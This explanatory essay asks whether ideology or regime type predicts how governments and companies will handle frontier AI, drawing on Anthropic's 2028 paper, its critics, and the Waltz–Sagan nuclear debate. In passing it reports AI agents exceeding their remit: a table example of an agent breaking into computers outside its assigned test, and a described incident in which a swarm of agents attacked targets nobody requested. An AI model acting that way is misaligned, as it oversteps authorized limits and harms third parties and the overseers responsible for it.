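# Can an actor's ideology predict how it will handle frontier AI?

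## What does it mean to predict stewardship from ideology?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, make these models. Somebody has to decide who may buy the chips that train them, who may use the strongest models and who may hold copies. People making those decisions often reason from political systems and professed values, expecting a democracy, or a company with a safety mission, to handle the technology well and a dictatorship to handle it badly. These expectations are forecasts of conduct and could be wrong. Officials and scholars made similar forecasts about nuclear weapons, which we can now compare with decades of conduct.

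### The case for democratic leadership

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published a full statement of this view, *2028*, in May 2026. The paper describes one future in which the United States and its allies hold a commanding lead in AI, and another in which developers in China have nearly caught up.

Anthropic expects AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028. It argues that the political system in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for its use, and that those rules will help determine whether the technology is safe and whose interests it serves. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limited their reach, and powerful AI may remove that limit. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) already uses AI to censor speech, police ethnic minorities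 in Xinjiang, and hack foreign companies and governments. China is also the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories trying to build the most advanced AI. Anthropic concludes that elected governments should set the rules, and that they can do so only if their countries' companies stay ahead.

The step about repression is the best supported, because it extends conduct already documented. The step from where a model is built to whose rules govern it is weaker. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized it two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding points out that the American start-up Perplexity lets subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and once offered a version of a DeepSeek model retrained to remove its censorship. In that case, Perplexity offered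 the model without the Chinese developer's political constraints. Ding also compares the argument to the old hope that the internet would spread democracy, which it failed to do in China, Russia or Iran.

Predicting stewardship from ideology also assumes that the builders of an AI will stay in control of it. If they lose control, their politics matter much less. The same assumption underlies the "dominance doctrine", the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups earlier statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner under this doctrine.

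Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It asks the US government to stop restricted chips from reaching Chinese laboratories, to punish distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and to promote American AI abroad. All three would hold back its competitors or widen its market. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a technology executive who calls the risk of business customers switching to cheaper models "existential". According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), the company warns in its share-offering filing that copying could let competitors launch products at lower cost. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was already ahead of its competitors commercially when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes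 other large technology firms pressing the China argument in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings.

Still, not all of Anthropic's interests favor this belief. Zhou's summary of the filing also lists limits on serving China-linked customers as a threat to Anthropic's business. And in a January 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported, Amodei named AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, which is unusual for the head of an AI company to volunteer. A motive to believe something is a reason to look for evidence from outside the company, but it does not make the belief false.

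### Has anyone justified the assumption?

In April 2025, a year before Anthropic's paper, Tomás B. (2025) asked for that kind of justification in a post on the online forum LessWrong, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* Prominent Americans seemed to treat it as an axiom that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the tasks people do, would be better if it served the US government than if it served the CCP. Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, asked whether anyone had written down why. The post granted for the sake of argument that a great power could make an AGI serve its national interest, and asked what life would then be like for a foreigner under each country's AGI.

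The replies are useful mainly because they give such different reasons. One commenter pointed to American courts, voters, journalists and nonprofits, which might restrain a reckless project or a grab for power. Another expected China to share the wealth from AI more fairly, since American growth had gone mostly to the rich. A third compared the countries' laboratories rather than the character of their leaders, and thought Chinese laboratories were doing much less work on how to keep a superintelligent system under control. Someone else responded by citing a report from the consultancy Concordia AI as evidence that China did have a debate about AI safety.

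These answers rest on separate grounds, and the terms for them need to stay separate too.

**Regime type** is a state's form of government, either democracy or one of several kinds of autocracy. The reply about courts and voters is an argument from regime type.

**Ideology** is the doctrine an actor professes about politics and its own purpose. It can be a poor guide even to the policies it seems to imply. One objection to the commenter who expected China to share its wealth was that Xi Jinping, China's leader, has spoken against "welfarism" and has preferred investment in industry to handouts for consumers. Someone who expected generous benefits because China calls itself socialist would have been wrong.

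**Stated values** are what an actor says it will and will not do, in charters, pledges, policies and speeches. For example, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and that the company must balance this purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. Such a charter creates a duty, but only the company's conduct can show how it strikes the balance.

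**Diffusion** is the spread of a capability to more actors. It can happen through sale, release, theft, imitation or independent development, so a government that blocks one route may leave others open. (Ding uses the same word for something else, the slow adoption of a technology across an economy or an army.)

Anthropic uses both of the first two terms in its paper, warning about authoritarian regimes and hoping for AI systems "shaped by democratic values". A government can keep its elections while its leaders abandon those values, or its leaders can profess them while weakening the courts, so a forecaster would need to know whether the prediction is based on the type of regime or on its leaders' values.

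### Five parts of stewardship

The outcome needs the same care. "Handling AI responsibly" covers several kinds of conduct, and the word stewardship here stands for five of them.

| Part of stewardship | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint in use | Not using the technology to attack or coerce others | A government uses a model to shut down another country's power grid |
| Accident prevention | Preventing harm that nobody intended | An AI agent breaks into computers outside its assigned test |
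| Security against theft and transfer | Keeping the technology from people who should not have it | Spies copy the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model |
| Treatment of the people under its power | Respecting the rights of those the actor governs, employs or serves | Police use facial recognition to track an ethnic minority |
| Keeping commitments | Doing what the actor promised, even when that becomes expensive | A company drops a safety pledge because a competitor is catching up |

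A single actor can do well on one of these and badly on another, sometimes for the same reason. The LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026), prompted by a podcast in which the political scientist Victor Shih discussed the CCP, suggests that the party might step in sooner against a rogue AI than an American government that is reluctant to interfere with private firms. The party is preoccupied with holding power, so it has good reason to fear a rogue AI as a rival, and it already has officials close to AI development. The same preoccupation drives its repression. On this account, China would do badly on the treatment of people under its power and comparatively well on one aspect of accident prevention.

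The second half of that is conjecture, and the post raises a good objection. Officials in authoritarian systems may hide problems for fear of being labelled troublemakers, as the Chernobyl disaster suggests, and the party cannot act on a danger that nobody reports. But the example would hold even if China handled rogue AI badly, because evidence about Xinjiang, however damning, does not settle how China would handle it.

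The verdict also depends on how much weight each part is given. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from a broadly utilitarian view that some common objections to the CCP are less decisive over the long term than they seem. It concedes that such a future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake. Readers who agree on all the facts about Chinese conduct could therefore disagree about whether it is good stewardship.

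### What a fair test needs

To test whether ideology predicts stewardship, a researcher needs a forecast made beforehand, an observable outcome, a comparison group and at least one rival explanation.

The forecast has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Anthropic's statement that the transition to powerful AI is "less likely to go well" under authoritarian leadership would be hard to refute with any particular event. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises a sentence that is easier to test, from Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*: projects associated with the CCP "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment risks are the dangers of AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, so this is a forecast about accident prevention in both countries. The claim about US companies already looks too generous.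 In the same essay, Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, and says that similar, milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Forecasts also need precise dates, because both sides of a dispute can read a loosely worded one their own way. Ding mocks Anthropic for moving its forecast for transformative AI to 2028, from the 2026–2027 given in an essay Amodei published in January 2025. The charge is weaker than it sounds, because the later paper says the company expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, so an arrival in 2027 would fit both forecasts. Amodei also reported in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress drastically since about that summer.

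Outcomes are hard to observe because secrecy hides failures. One commenter replying to Tomás B. argued that Chinese censorship would keep the world from learning about accidents and reckless decisions. Another answered that leading laboratories publish little wherever they are. Either way, a count of known incidents would make the most candid actors look worse. Anthropic's incidents are known partly because Anthropic disclosed them, and an actor that disclosed nothing would appear to have had none. A fair measure applies the same test to both sides, as some comparisons of Chinese and American models now do.

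Most arguments about AI compare one democracy with one autocracy, and that comparison is their weakest point. The United States and China differ in regime type, but American laboratories also have more chips, more money and a lead. If Chinese laboratories take less care, any of those differences could be the cause. Separating them would take a trailing laboratory in a democracy, a leading one in an autocracy, or the same laboratory at two different times. Anthropic's paper has a small example of the last. Chinese developers have often released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and Anthropic criticizes this because users can remove the safeguards. Anthropic also reports that those developers now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. The CCP governed throughout, so regime type alone cannot explain the change.

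Factors other than ideology may also explain an actor's conduct. An actor may behave well out of self-interest, as when a party curbs AI to protect its own rule. It may lack the capability to do worse. Or internal checks may stop a leader from acting as they wish. Internal checks are hard to treat as a separate explanation because they are part of what defines a democracy. If they explain good conduct, that supports forecasts from regime type and weakens the case for forecasts from professed values. A forecaster should then also look at the checks directly, because a democracy can lose them and some autocracies have more of them than others.

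Anthropic offers another rival explanation. It argues that a neck-and-neck race would press companies in both countries to release models sooner and with less testing, and would make both governments reluctant to regulate. On that reasoning, an American and a Chinese laboratory in the same position would take the same safety shortcuts. Anthropic uses both this argument and its argument about authoritarianism to support an American lead, but the two arguments imply different behaviour from a democracy that fell behind. Ding doubts that a large lead is necessarily safer. He cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which, when teams have only private information, adding teams increases the danger at low levels of capability and reduces it at higher ones.

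### Character and circumstance

The mistake that most threatens forecasts of this kind is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character when their circumstances caused it. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had American students read essays for or against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba and then estimate what each writer really believed. Even students who knew that the writer had been told which side to take rated the writers of pro-Castro essays as more favourable to Castro than the writers of anti-Castro essays, though the gap was smaller than when the writers had chosen freely.

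The experiment involved students, so it cannot show how far analysts make the same mistake about states and companies. But analysts could easily make it. A Chinese laboratory that skips a safety test may be short of chips, money and time, and an observer who already distrusts the CCP will be inclined to blame the regime. The mistake can also work in an actor's favour, because an American company that can wait without much risk looks principled when it does. Amodei's own proposal, as Bauschard summarises it, would have companies in democracies slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. How much restraint they showed would then depend on that lead, whatever their values.

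A forecast can attribute an actor's behavior to its character when the real cause is its circumstances, and still be right for years if those circumstances last. If Chinese laboratories stay behind and keep cutting corners to catch up, the rule that "authoritarian laboratories are careless" will seem sound. It could fail as soon as their position changed, and chip controls and limits on access to models are meant to change their position. Better evidence comes from cases where an actor had a choice and the responsible option required it to give something up.

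## Does holding nuclear weapons make any government cautious?

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, thought that people who worried about new nuclear states were wrong to infer how a state would behave abroad from what it was like at home. They asked whether its rulers were responsible, stable and competent. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Waltz argued that the weapons would make almost any government careful, because using them against another nuclear state would invite ruin. He expected the world to have ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states someday, and he thought their gradual arrival would make wars rarer. Scholars call this view proliferation optimism. Proliferation pessimists think that each new nuclear state makes disaster more likely.

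### Why a few bombs might be enough

A state can discourage an attack by building defenses too strong to break through, or by threatening to punish the attacker. Nuclear weapons make punishment much easier, because a country can destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army. Waltz thought this changed how leaders reason about war. In 1853 and 1854 Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War with vague plans and hopes of an easy victory. Leaders could be that careless when even a defeat would do only limited damage, but leaders facing a nuclear enemy have to wonder whether their country will survive.

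The threat of retaliation deters even when retaliation is unlikely. Suppose an attacker would gain G if its victim did not retaliate and lose L if the victim did, and let p be the probability of retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, or equivalently if p is less than G/(G + L). If the loss would be a thousand times the gain, a one-in-a-thousand chance of retaliation is enough to make the expected loss exceed the expected gain. Waltz similarly argued that a country can sensibly attack a conventional enemy when success is probable, but a nuclear one only when success is assured.

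Waltz concluded that small, crude arsenals were enough to deter an attack. To disarm an enemy, an attacker would have to know how many warheads it had, where all of them were, and that none would move before the strike landed. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised it could destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. A poor state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and leave other countries to guess how many were real. American planners once thought that deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of its people, which Waltz considered absurdly high. He doubted that Libya would try to destroy Israel's weapons if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi.

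One objection is that retaliation is pointless once deterrence has failed, so a ruthless enemy might strike first and count on its victim to hold back. Waltz replied that no attacker could count on that, because its own cities could be destroyed if the country it had just bombed did retaliate.

### Why a ruler's beliefs should hardly matter

If this argument is right, regime type and ideology should have little effect on whether a state uses nuclear weapons. A ruler does not have to be wise, democratic or even especially rational, as long as they avoid catastrophic risks. Waltz tested the idea on Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, who were often cited at the time as rulers too irrational to trust with the bomb. Amin slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but he stopped goading Britain once it seemed British troops might come. Qaddafi exchanged commando raids and air strikes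 with Egypt in July 1977, then let other Arab leaders mediate. Waltz also argued that revolutionary states rarely keep a revolutionary foreign policy for long, because stronger states can punish them for it.

Waltz kept to this position for decades. He later wrote that a government need not dwell on what kind of state it was trying to deter, or study that state's leaders closely. Sagan quotes this passage in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Sagan and Waltz, 2003), a book with the same title as the 1981 paper. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of their debate in The National Interest, reports that a passage about the caution of a nuclear Libya in the 1995 text later became a passage about Iraq. Under Waltz's theory, the argument is the same for either country.

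Hitler is a harder case. Waltz thought that nuclear weapons would have deterred him in the 1930s, when his gambles rested on realistic calculations. But he conceded that it was easy to imagine Hitler firing them in 1945, when enemy armies were closing in and he had nothing left to lose. Waltz answered that a defeated ruler's orders may go unheeded, as apparently happened when Hitler ordered gas warfare early that year, and that no country would push a nuclear enemy so close to defeat. This argument is weaker than the rest because it relies on disobedient subordinates and prudent enemies, when the theory was supposed to work through the ruler's own fear.

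Waltz expected some states to be more careful than others because of their position. He expected weak states to take fewer risks than strong ones because they could lose so much so quickly. He pointed out that NATO, an alliance made up mostly of democracies, planned to use nuclear weapons first if its conventional troops could not hold.

Waltz's theory covers only restraint in use, one of the five parts of stewardship. Amin was cautious toward Britain while he was killing Ugandans, and Waltz never suggested that a nuclear arsenal would have made him treat his own people better.

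### The conditions Waltz needs

The optimistic conclusion depends on several conditions.

- The weapons spread slowly. Waltz opposed handing them out, because he thought states needed time to learn to live with them. Events have favored him here. President Kennedy speculated in 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen to twenty by 1975. Decades later, Waltz, in *Waltz Responds*, counted nine nuclear states in all.
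- Nuclear states have a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. They must also be able to sit out a false alarm without firing, and to prevent accidents and unauthorized launches.
- The victim can identify the attacker. Waltz thought that no government could be sure of staying anonymous, so none would take the chance.
- The ruler wants to survive and to have a country left to rule. Beliefs could still matter here, since a leader who welcomed destruction would have no reason to fear retaliation.

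Even when all of these conditions hold, the threat protects only what a state would plainly risk its own destruction to keep. Waltz thought that attacks on territory Israel occupied would remain possible, because few people would believe that Israel would commit national suicide over disputed land. Nuclear states can also fight where neither has much at stake, and Waltz gave the American war in Southeast Asia as an example.

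### Would the generals let the theory work?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, became Waltz's best-known critic. He argues that states act through large organizations rather than as single minds. These organizations run on routines, notice mainly what past experience has taught them to look for, and contain units that pursue their own interests. A government may want to avoid nuclear war and still have armed forces whose habits make one more likely. Sagan therefore doubts that military organizations would refrain from preventive war, build forces that could survive an attack, or prevent accidents. He takes most of his evidence from the United States, which he treats as a hard test of his argument because civilian control of the military is strong there. If American officers had these biases, he expects the biases to be worse elsewhere.

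A preventive war is an attack on a rival before it becomes dangerous. Sagan argues that military officers are prone to favor one because they tend to think war is inevitable in the long run, so they would rather fight while ahead. They also learn to define victory as beating the enemy's forces, and they leave the aftermath to politicians.

The American record from the early Cold War is alarming. In September 1950 President Truman fired Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, for advocating preventive nuclear war to the press. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the United States, and urged them to be ready to support decisions that might mean general war before then. In 1954 a Joint Chiefs study group briefed President Eisenhower on a report that, according to a memorandum of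 the time, pointed toward deliberately starting a war with the Soviet Union. Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left a starving, ungoverned wasteland from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

Truman had called preventive war "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries". But the officers he and Eisenhower overruled served a democracy, so democracy did not remove the temptation to start such a war, though it may have helped leaders resist it. A 1950 National Security Council policy paper argued against a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. Civilian leaders in a dictatorship could also refuse. In 1969 the Soviet military prepared for a possible strike on China's nuclear facilities, but the Politburo did not approve it.

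Waltz answered first that preventive strikes make little sense at any stage. Early on, the attacker would have to destroy the victim's whole potential to build a bomb, strike repeatedly, or occupy the country. Later, the victim might already have a weapon to fire back. He thought Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in June 1981 had only made Arab states more determined. He also answered that soldiers may be more cautious than civilians, since generals dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. Sagan partly agrees about crises. When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, Truman's senior military and civilian advisers both opposed using the atomic bomb. But Sagan's claim concerns a rival that is growing stronger, and officers and civilians disagreed about how to handle that situation.

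Sagan has good evidence that some officers wanted preventive war, but what governments actually did better supports Waltz. American generals were still arguing for war years after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so a small Soviet arsenal did not frighten everyone. Yet no country has launched a preventive nuclear war, and Sagan himself says the documents do not show that the United States almost did.

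### Building forces that survive

Sagan found that several armed forces had left their nuclear weapons exposed to attack. Waltz found it hard to imagine a state doing this, because he thought nobody wants a fragile arsenal and warheads are small enough to hide and move. In the 1950s the US Strategic Air Command planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases that a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed. It changed the plan only after analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, bypassed the command and went to senior Air Force leaders. Navy leaders resisted the submarine-launched missile, which later became the safest part of the American arsenal, because they feared it would take money from traditional programs.

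Military routines can make a force vulnerable even when it appears safe. In the early 1970s the US Navy tapped an underwater cable in the Sea of Okhotsk and learned when and where Soviet missile submarines would patrol. Soviet commanders had sent many unencrypted messages through the cable and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor near it. In 1967 Egypt's air force had more than twice as many planes as Israel's, but it ended its dawn patrol at 7:30 each morning. Israel attacked at 7:45, while the pilots were having breakfast, and destroyed nearly all of the force within hours.

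Waltz replies that deterrence can tolerate a lot of this, because an attacker has to be certain of destroying every weapon. China tested a bomb in 1964 but, by Sagan's account, did not have a secure second-strike capability until the early 1980s. Nobody attacked it during those years, which is good evidence for Waltz, although it is only one case and China's enemies had other reasons to hold back. Sagan responds that Waltz is inconsistent, because he blamed the huge American and Soviet arsenals on "decades of fuzzy thinking" inside the two countries. If muddled thinking at home could make a state build far more weapons than it needed, it could also make a state protect them too little.

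Both of Sagan's arguments imply that the danger is greatest where civilians do not firmly control the armed forces. Many of the states likely to acquire the bomb had military governments, or civilian ones in which officers held great influence. Rulers who fear a coup may also promote officers for loyalty, which makes the army less competent, including at looking after nuclear weapons. Waltz answered that firm civilian control had never been a requirement, since the Soviet Union and China had both managed without it. Civilian control looked insecure to him in the Soviet Union, where serving officers sometimes sat in the Politburo, and in China the party and the army were fused.

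If Sagan is right, a forecaster should consider how a state is governed, and in particular how well its government controls the military. Knowing whether the state is a democracy or a dictatorship isn't enough, because a one-party state may control its generals tightly and an elected government may be too weak to give them orders. The ideology that a state's leaders profess is also a poor guide to how much control they have.

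Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, pointed out in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) that one disaster would prove Sagan right, whereas Waltz's prediction had to hold in every case. Decades without a nuclear war therefore support Waltz less than they seem to. Statisticians have tried to get around this problem by studying conflicts of every size.

### Counting wars between nuclear states

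Most of these studies use data that record, for every pair of states in every year, whether the pair fought, how seriously, and whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) analyzed such data with a regression method that accounts for the same pair appearing year after year, and controlled for other likely causes of war. Disputes and wars were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both did, war was much less likely, although the states took more risks in smaller disputes.

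That combination matches an old idea called the stability–instability paradox. If two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight a limited war.

*Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence* (Steward 2017) reports that Rauchhaus's 95% confidence interval put pairs of states without nuclear weapons at 893,000 to 8,531,000 times more likely to go to war than pairs in which both had them. A few decades of history cannot support an estimate that extreme. Steward, a mathematician writing at the US Air War College, attributes it to a known statistical problem called separation. If the data contain no wars between nuclear states, the best-fitting estimate is that such wars are impossible, which makes the ratio infinite. An ordinary regression moves toward infinity and returns whatever very large number it has reached when it stops.

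In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. The earlier work had implied a 2.7-million-fold reduction. Bell and Miller used Firth logit, a technique that penalizes extreme estimates and so gives a finite answer even when an event never occurs. Their estimate also depended on a single event, the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan. According to Steward, a difference of about a hundred battlefield deaths determines whether that conflict counts as a war.

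| Study | How many times likelier a non-nuclear pair was to go to war than a nuclear pair | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchhaus | About 2.7 million | 893,000 to 8,531,000 |
| Bell and Miller, Kargil left out | 1.6 | 0.09 to 30 |
| Bell and Miller, Kargil counted | 0.47 | 0.08 to 3.0 |

Nuclear pairs look somewhat more peaceful than other pairs if Kargil is left out, and about twice as warlike if it is counted. Both intervals include 1 (no difference), but they also include large effects in either direction. Bell and Miller's result is a good reason to reject the figure of 2.7 million, but not to conclude that nuclear weapons have no effect on war.

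### Do nuclear weapons embolden their owners?

Bell and Miller also found that pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict, though not more wars. They suggested that states expand their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons and so have more to dispute. If they are right, this would count against Waltz's view that new nuclear states would behave more carefully than before.

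Bell and Miller's finding has not held up well. In *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), Suh reanalyzed it and showed that it depended heavily on two choices. Bell and Miller had included every pair of states, even those with no plausible reason to fight, and had pooled all the observations without accounting for lasting differences between pairs. When Suh accounted for those differences, the emboldening effect became much less robust. A deterrent effect remained, since other states were less likely to target nuclear-armed ones in military disputes. In a shorter account, *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* (2022), Suh explains that a nuclear threat may be easier to believe when a state is defending its own territory than when it is seizing someone else's. Of these results, Suh's is the most favorable to Waltz, who had made almost the same argument.

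Caution in direct disputes may push conflict elsewhere. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier studies disagreed because they overlooked indirect conflict, in which states work against each other without fighting face to face. They added a measure of it to the existing data and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. This is consistent with Waltz's view that nuclear states could be bolder where little was at stake for them. But the people living in those places may have a great deal at stake, and calling two governments cautious while they fuel someone else's war uses the word narrowly. Nuclear states also include the world's great powers, which have more clients and more distant interests than most countries, so some of their indirect conflict might have happened without the bomb.

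### Why the estimates differ so much

The data sets are huge, but very little of the data concerns nuclear rivals. In *No paradox here?*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) counted 13,813 pairs of non-nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, with 513,622 yearly observations, but only 44 nuclear pairs, with 1,115 observations. Twenty-five of the nuclear pairs had no recorded conflict, and some, like Britain and France, were allies.

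War is so rare that 1,115 observations can reveal little about how nuclear weapons affect it. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary pair of states goes to war once in 5,000 years. If nuclear weapons made no difference, we would expect about 0.2 wars among the nuclear pairs, with an 80% chance of seeing none. A researcher who saw none might conclude that nuclear weapons had eliminated war between the states that have them. If there were a single war, nuclear pairs would appear more than four times as likely to fight as other pairs. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether Kargil is classified as a war.

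The choice of comparison group can be just as important. Most non-nuclear pairs resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight over, while the nuclear pairs include India and Pakistan. So although the average level of conflict on Bailo and Goldsmith's scale was 0.25 for nuclear pairs and 0.01 for non-nuclear ones, that gap doesn't show that nuclear weapons cause conflict. A better comparison would be with India and Pakistan in a world where neither had gone nuclear. Bailo and Goldsmith used synthetic control, which combines several other pairs into an artificial one, to estimate what would have happened without the change for India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. Only one of the three fitted the prediction that conventional conflict would rise after the states went nuclear.

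Looking only at the most dangerous moments leaves even fewer cases to learn from. Steward identifies three crises in which nuclear war was a credible possibility but did not happen: Cuba in 1962, the Middle East war of 1973 and Kargil. If each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the probability of getting through all three would still have been about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At the usual 95% confidence level, three crises without nuclear war rule out only a risk above roughly 63% per crisis. Steward adds that trade and the wealth that rich countries stand to lose could also explain why great powers have avoided fighting each other.

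Waltz's claim about regimes is even harder to test this way. Suh notes that some experts think personalist leaders, who dominate their party, army and bureaucracy, accept more risk than others, and that this could help explain Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine. To check whether such leaders are less cautious with nuclear weapons, a researcher would have to divide the 44 pairs again by type of government, and the result would then depend on a few long rivalries.

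## What did American officials predict about a nuclear China, and what happened?

China tested its first atomic bomb on October 16, 1964, at Lop Nur in Xinjiang. By then American officials had spent several years writing secret forecasts of what Mao Zedong's government would do with one. Historians can now read many of these forecasts and compare them with six decades of Chinese conduct. This single case is worth examining closely because the statistics on nuclear rivalries cover too few cases to show how particular kinds of government behave.

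In *Blasts from the Past*, the historian Francis Gavin calls China in 1964 a "far more terrifying" threat than Saddam Hussein's Iraq or the other "rogue" regimes that worried Washington in the early 2000s. If an alarming ideology reliably led to nuclear aggression, China should have become aggressive once it had the bomb.

### What Mao said about nuclear war

In January 1955 Mao told Finland's ambassador that even if American bombs blew up the whole earth, it would hardly matter to the universe, "though it might be a major event for the solar system". Krepon (2014) quotes this in *Mao on the Bomb*, alongside Mao's better-known description of the bomb as a "paper tiger".

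Mao's speech to a conference of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957 was more disturbing. In the *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (Mao, 1957), he estimated that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half. He said that the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone, and the population would recover within a century.

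Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, treats Mao's view as a willingness to trade half of humanity for the victory of socialism, but the speech supports a narrower reading. Mao was describing what would happen if the imperialists forced a war on China. He called the prospect "very scary" and said the communist countries should do everything they could to get fifteen years of peace. Foreign officials had no way to be sure whether he wanted a nuclear war or was only claiming that socialism would outlast one.

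China's conduct also gave them reasons to worry. Its troops had fought the Americans in Korea. During the Cuban missile crisis, according to Zhao, Mao used editorials in the *People's Daily* to attack Moscow's settlement with Washington and to support Fidel Castro, who wanted to keep the Soviet weapons. The government had kept spending heavily on its bomb while at least 30 million Chinese starved. Zhao writes that Mao's recklessness so alarmed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he ended Soviet help for the nuclear program in 1959.

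Mao could also sound moderate. In January 1965, three months after the test, he spoke with the American journalist Edgar Snow. *Interview with Mao*, Snow's account, paraphrases him as saying that "paper tiger" had only been a figure of speech, that China did not want many bombs because probably no nation would dare to use them, and that countries that had to fight should stick to conventional weapons. Forecasters could have found support in Mao's words for almost any prediction.

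### Six forecasts

*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014), a collection of declassified documents, includes forecasts from six groups in or close to the US government.

| Author | Date | Reasoning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | June 1961 | The bomb would embolden a government that was already hostile | A more "truculent and militant" China, with other countries under pressure to accommodate it |
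| Institute for Defense Analyses, a think tank working for the Pentagon | August–September 1962 | China might overrate its strength, and its exposed weapons might tempt the United States to attack them | A higher risk that China would escalate a war to nuclear use |
| RAND Corporation | August 1962–March 1963 | China had been cautious so far, and a major war would be very risky for it | "Cautious and rational" policy, seeking gains where the risk was acceptable |
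| State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research | May 1963 | China was weak, feared retaliation and could not count on Soviet support | No "rash military action", but probes where the other side looked soft |
| Robert Johnson, State Department | April 1964 | American forces could devastate China, which could not do the same to the United States | A threat too small to justify a costly or risky attack on China's nuclear sites |
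| Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs | October 1964 | China's forces would grow quickly, and it wanted to reduce American power in Asia | The power to destroy four American cities by 1975, and a possible 100 million American deaths in a serious conflict by 1980 |

RAND, the intelligence bureau and Johnson all based their forecasts on China's position. Johnson had argued in an earlier study that China was "exceedingly unlikely" to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack. These forecasts depended only on Mao recognizing that the United States could destroy his country, not on his being moderate or sincere. Waltz later made roughly the same argument about nuclear states in general.

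The alarming forecasts had less in common. Of the three, the Joint Chiefs' forecast comes closest to an argument from the character of the Chinese government. The Institute for Defense Analyses worried about miscalculation and about an American attack on vulnerable Chinese weapons, dangers that don't depend on communism. The Office of International Security Affairs started from an assumption about how fast China could build missiles. Its figure of 100 million deaths was an estimate of what China would be able to do in a war, not a prediction that China would start one.

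Others made the plainest arguments from ideology. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a history of the American debate, reports that President Kennedy based his thinking on the belief that Soviet leaders were more responsible about nuclear war than Chinese ones. Specialists at the CIA and the State Department agreed. The columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in 1963 about the "madness of Mao Tse-tung" and argued that destroying China's nuclear program would take only a "few rather small bangs".

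Some official forecasts were so hedged that events could hardly refute them. In July 1963 the intelligence agencies predicted that a small nuclear force would not make China take much greater military risks, but also that China would feel stronger and probably become more assertive. The acting director of the State Department's intelligence bureau noted that the two conclusions seemed to contradict each other. In another paragraph, the agencies expected Chinese leaders to "react rationally" but did not exclude "radical new external courses". Richard Ewing, who worked at the bureau, wanted that paragraph removed. He called it a "saving" paragraph, included so that the agencies could claim to have warned of a disaster they did not expect.

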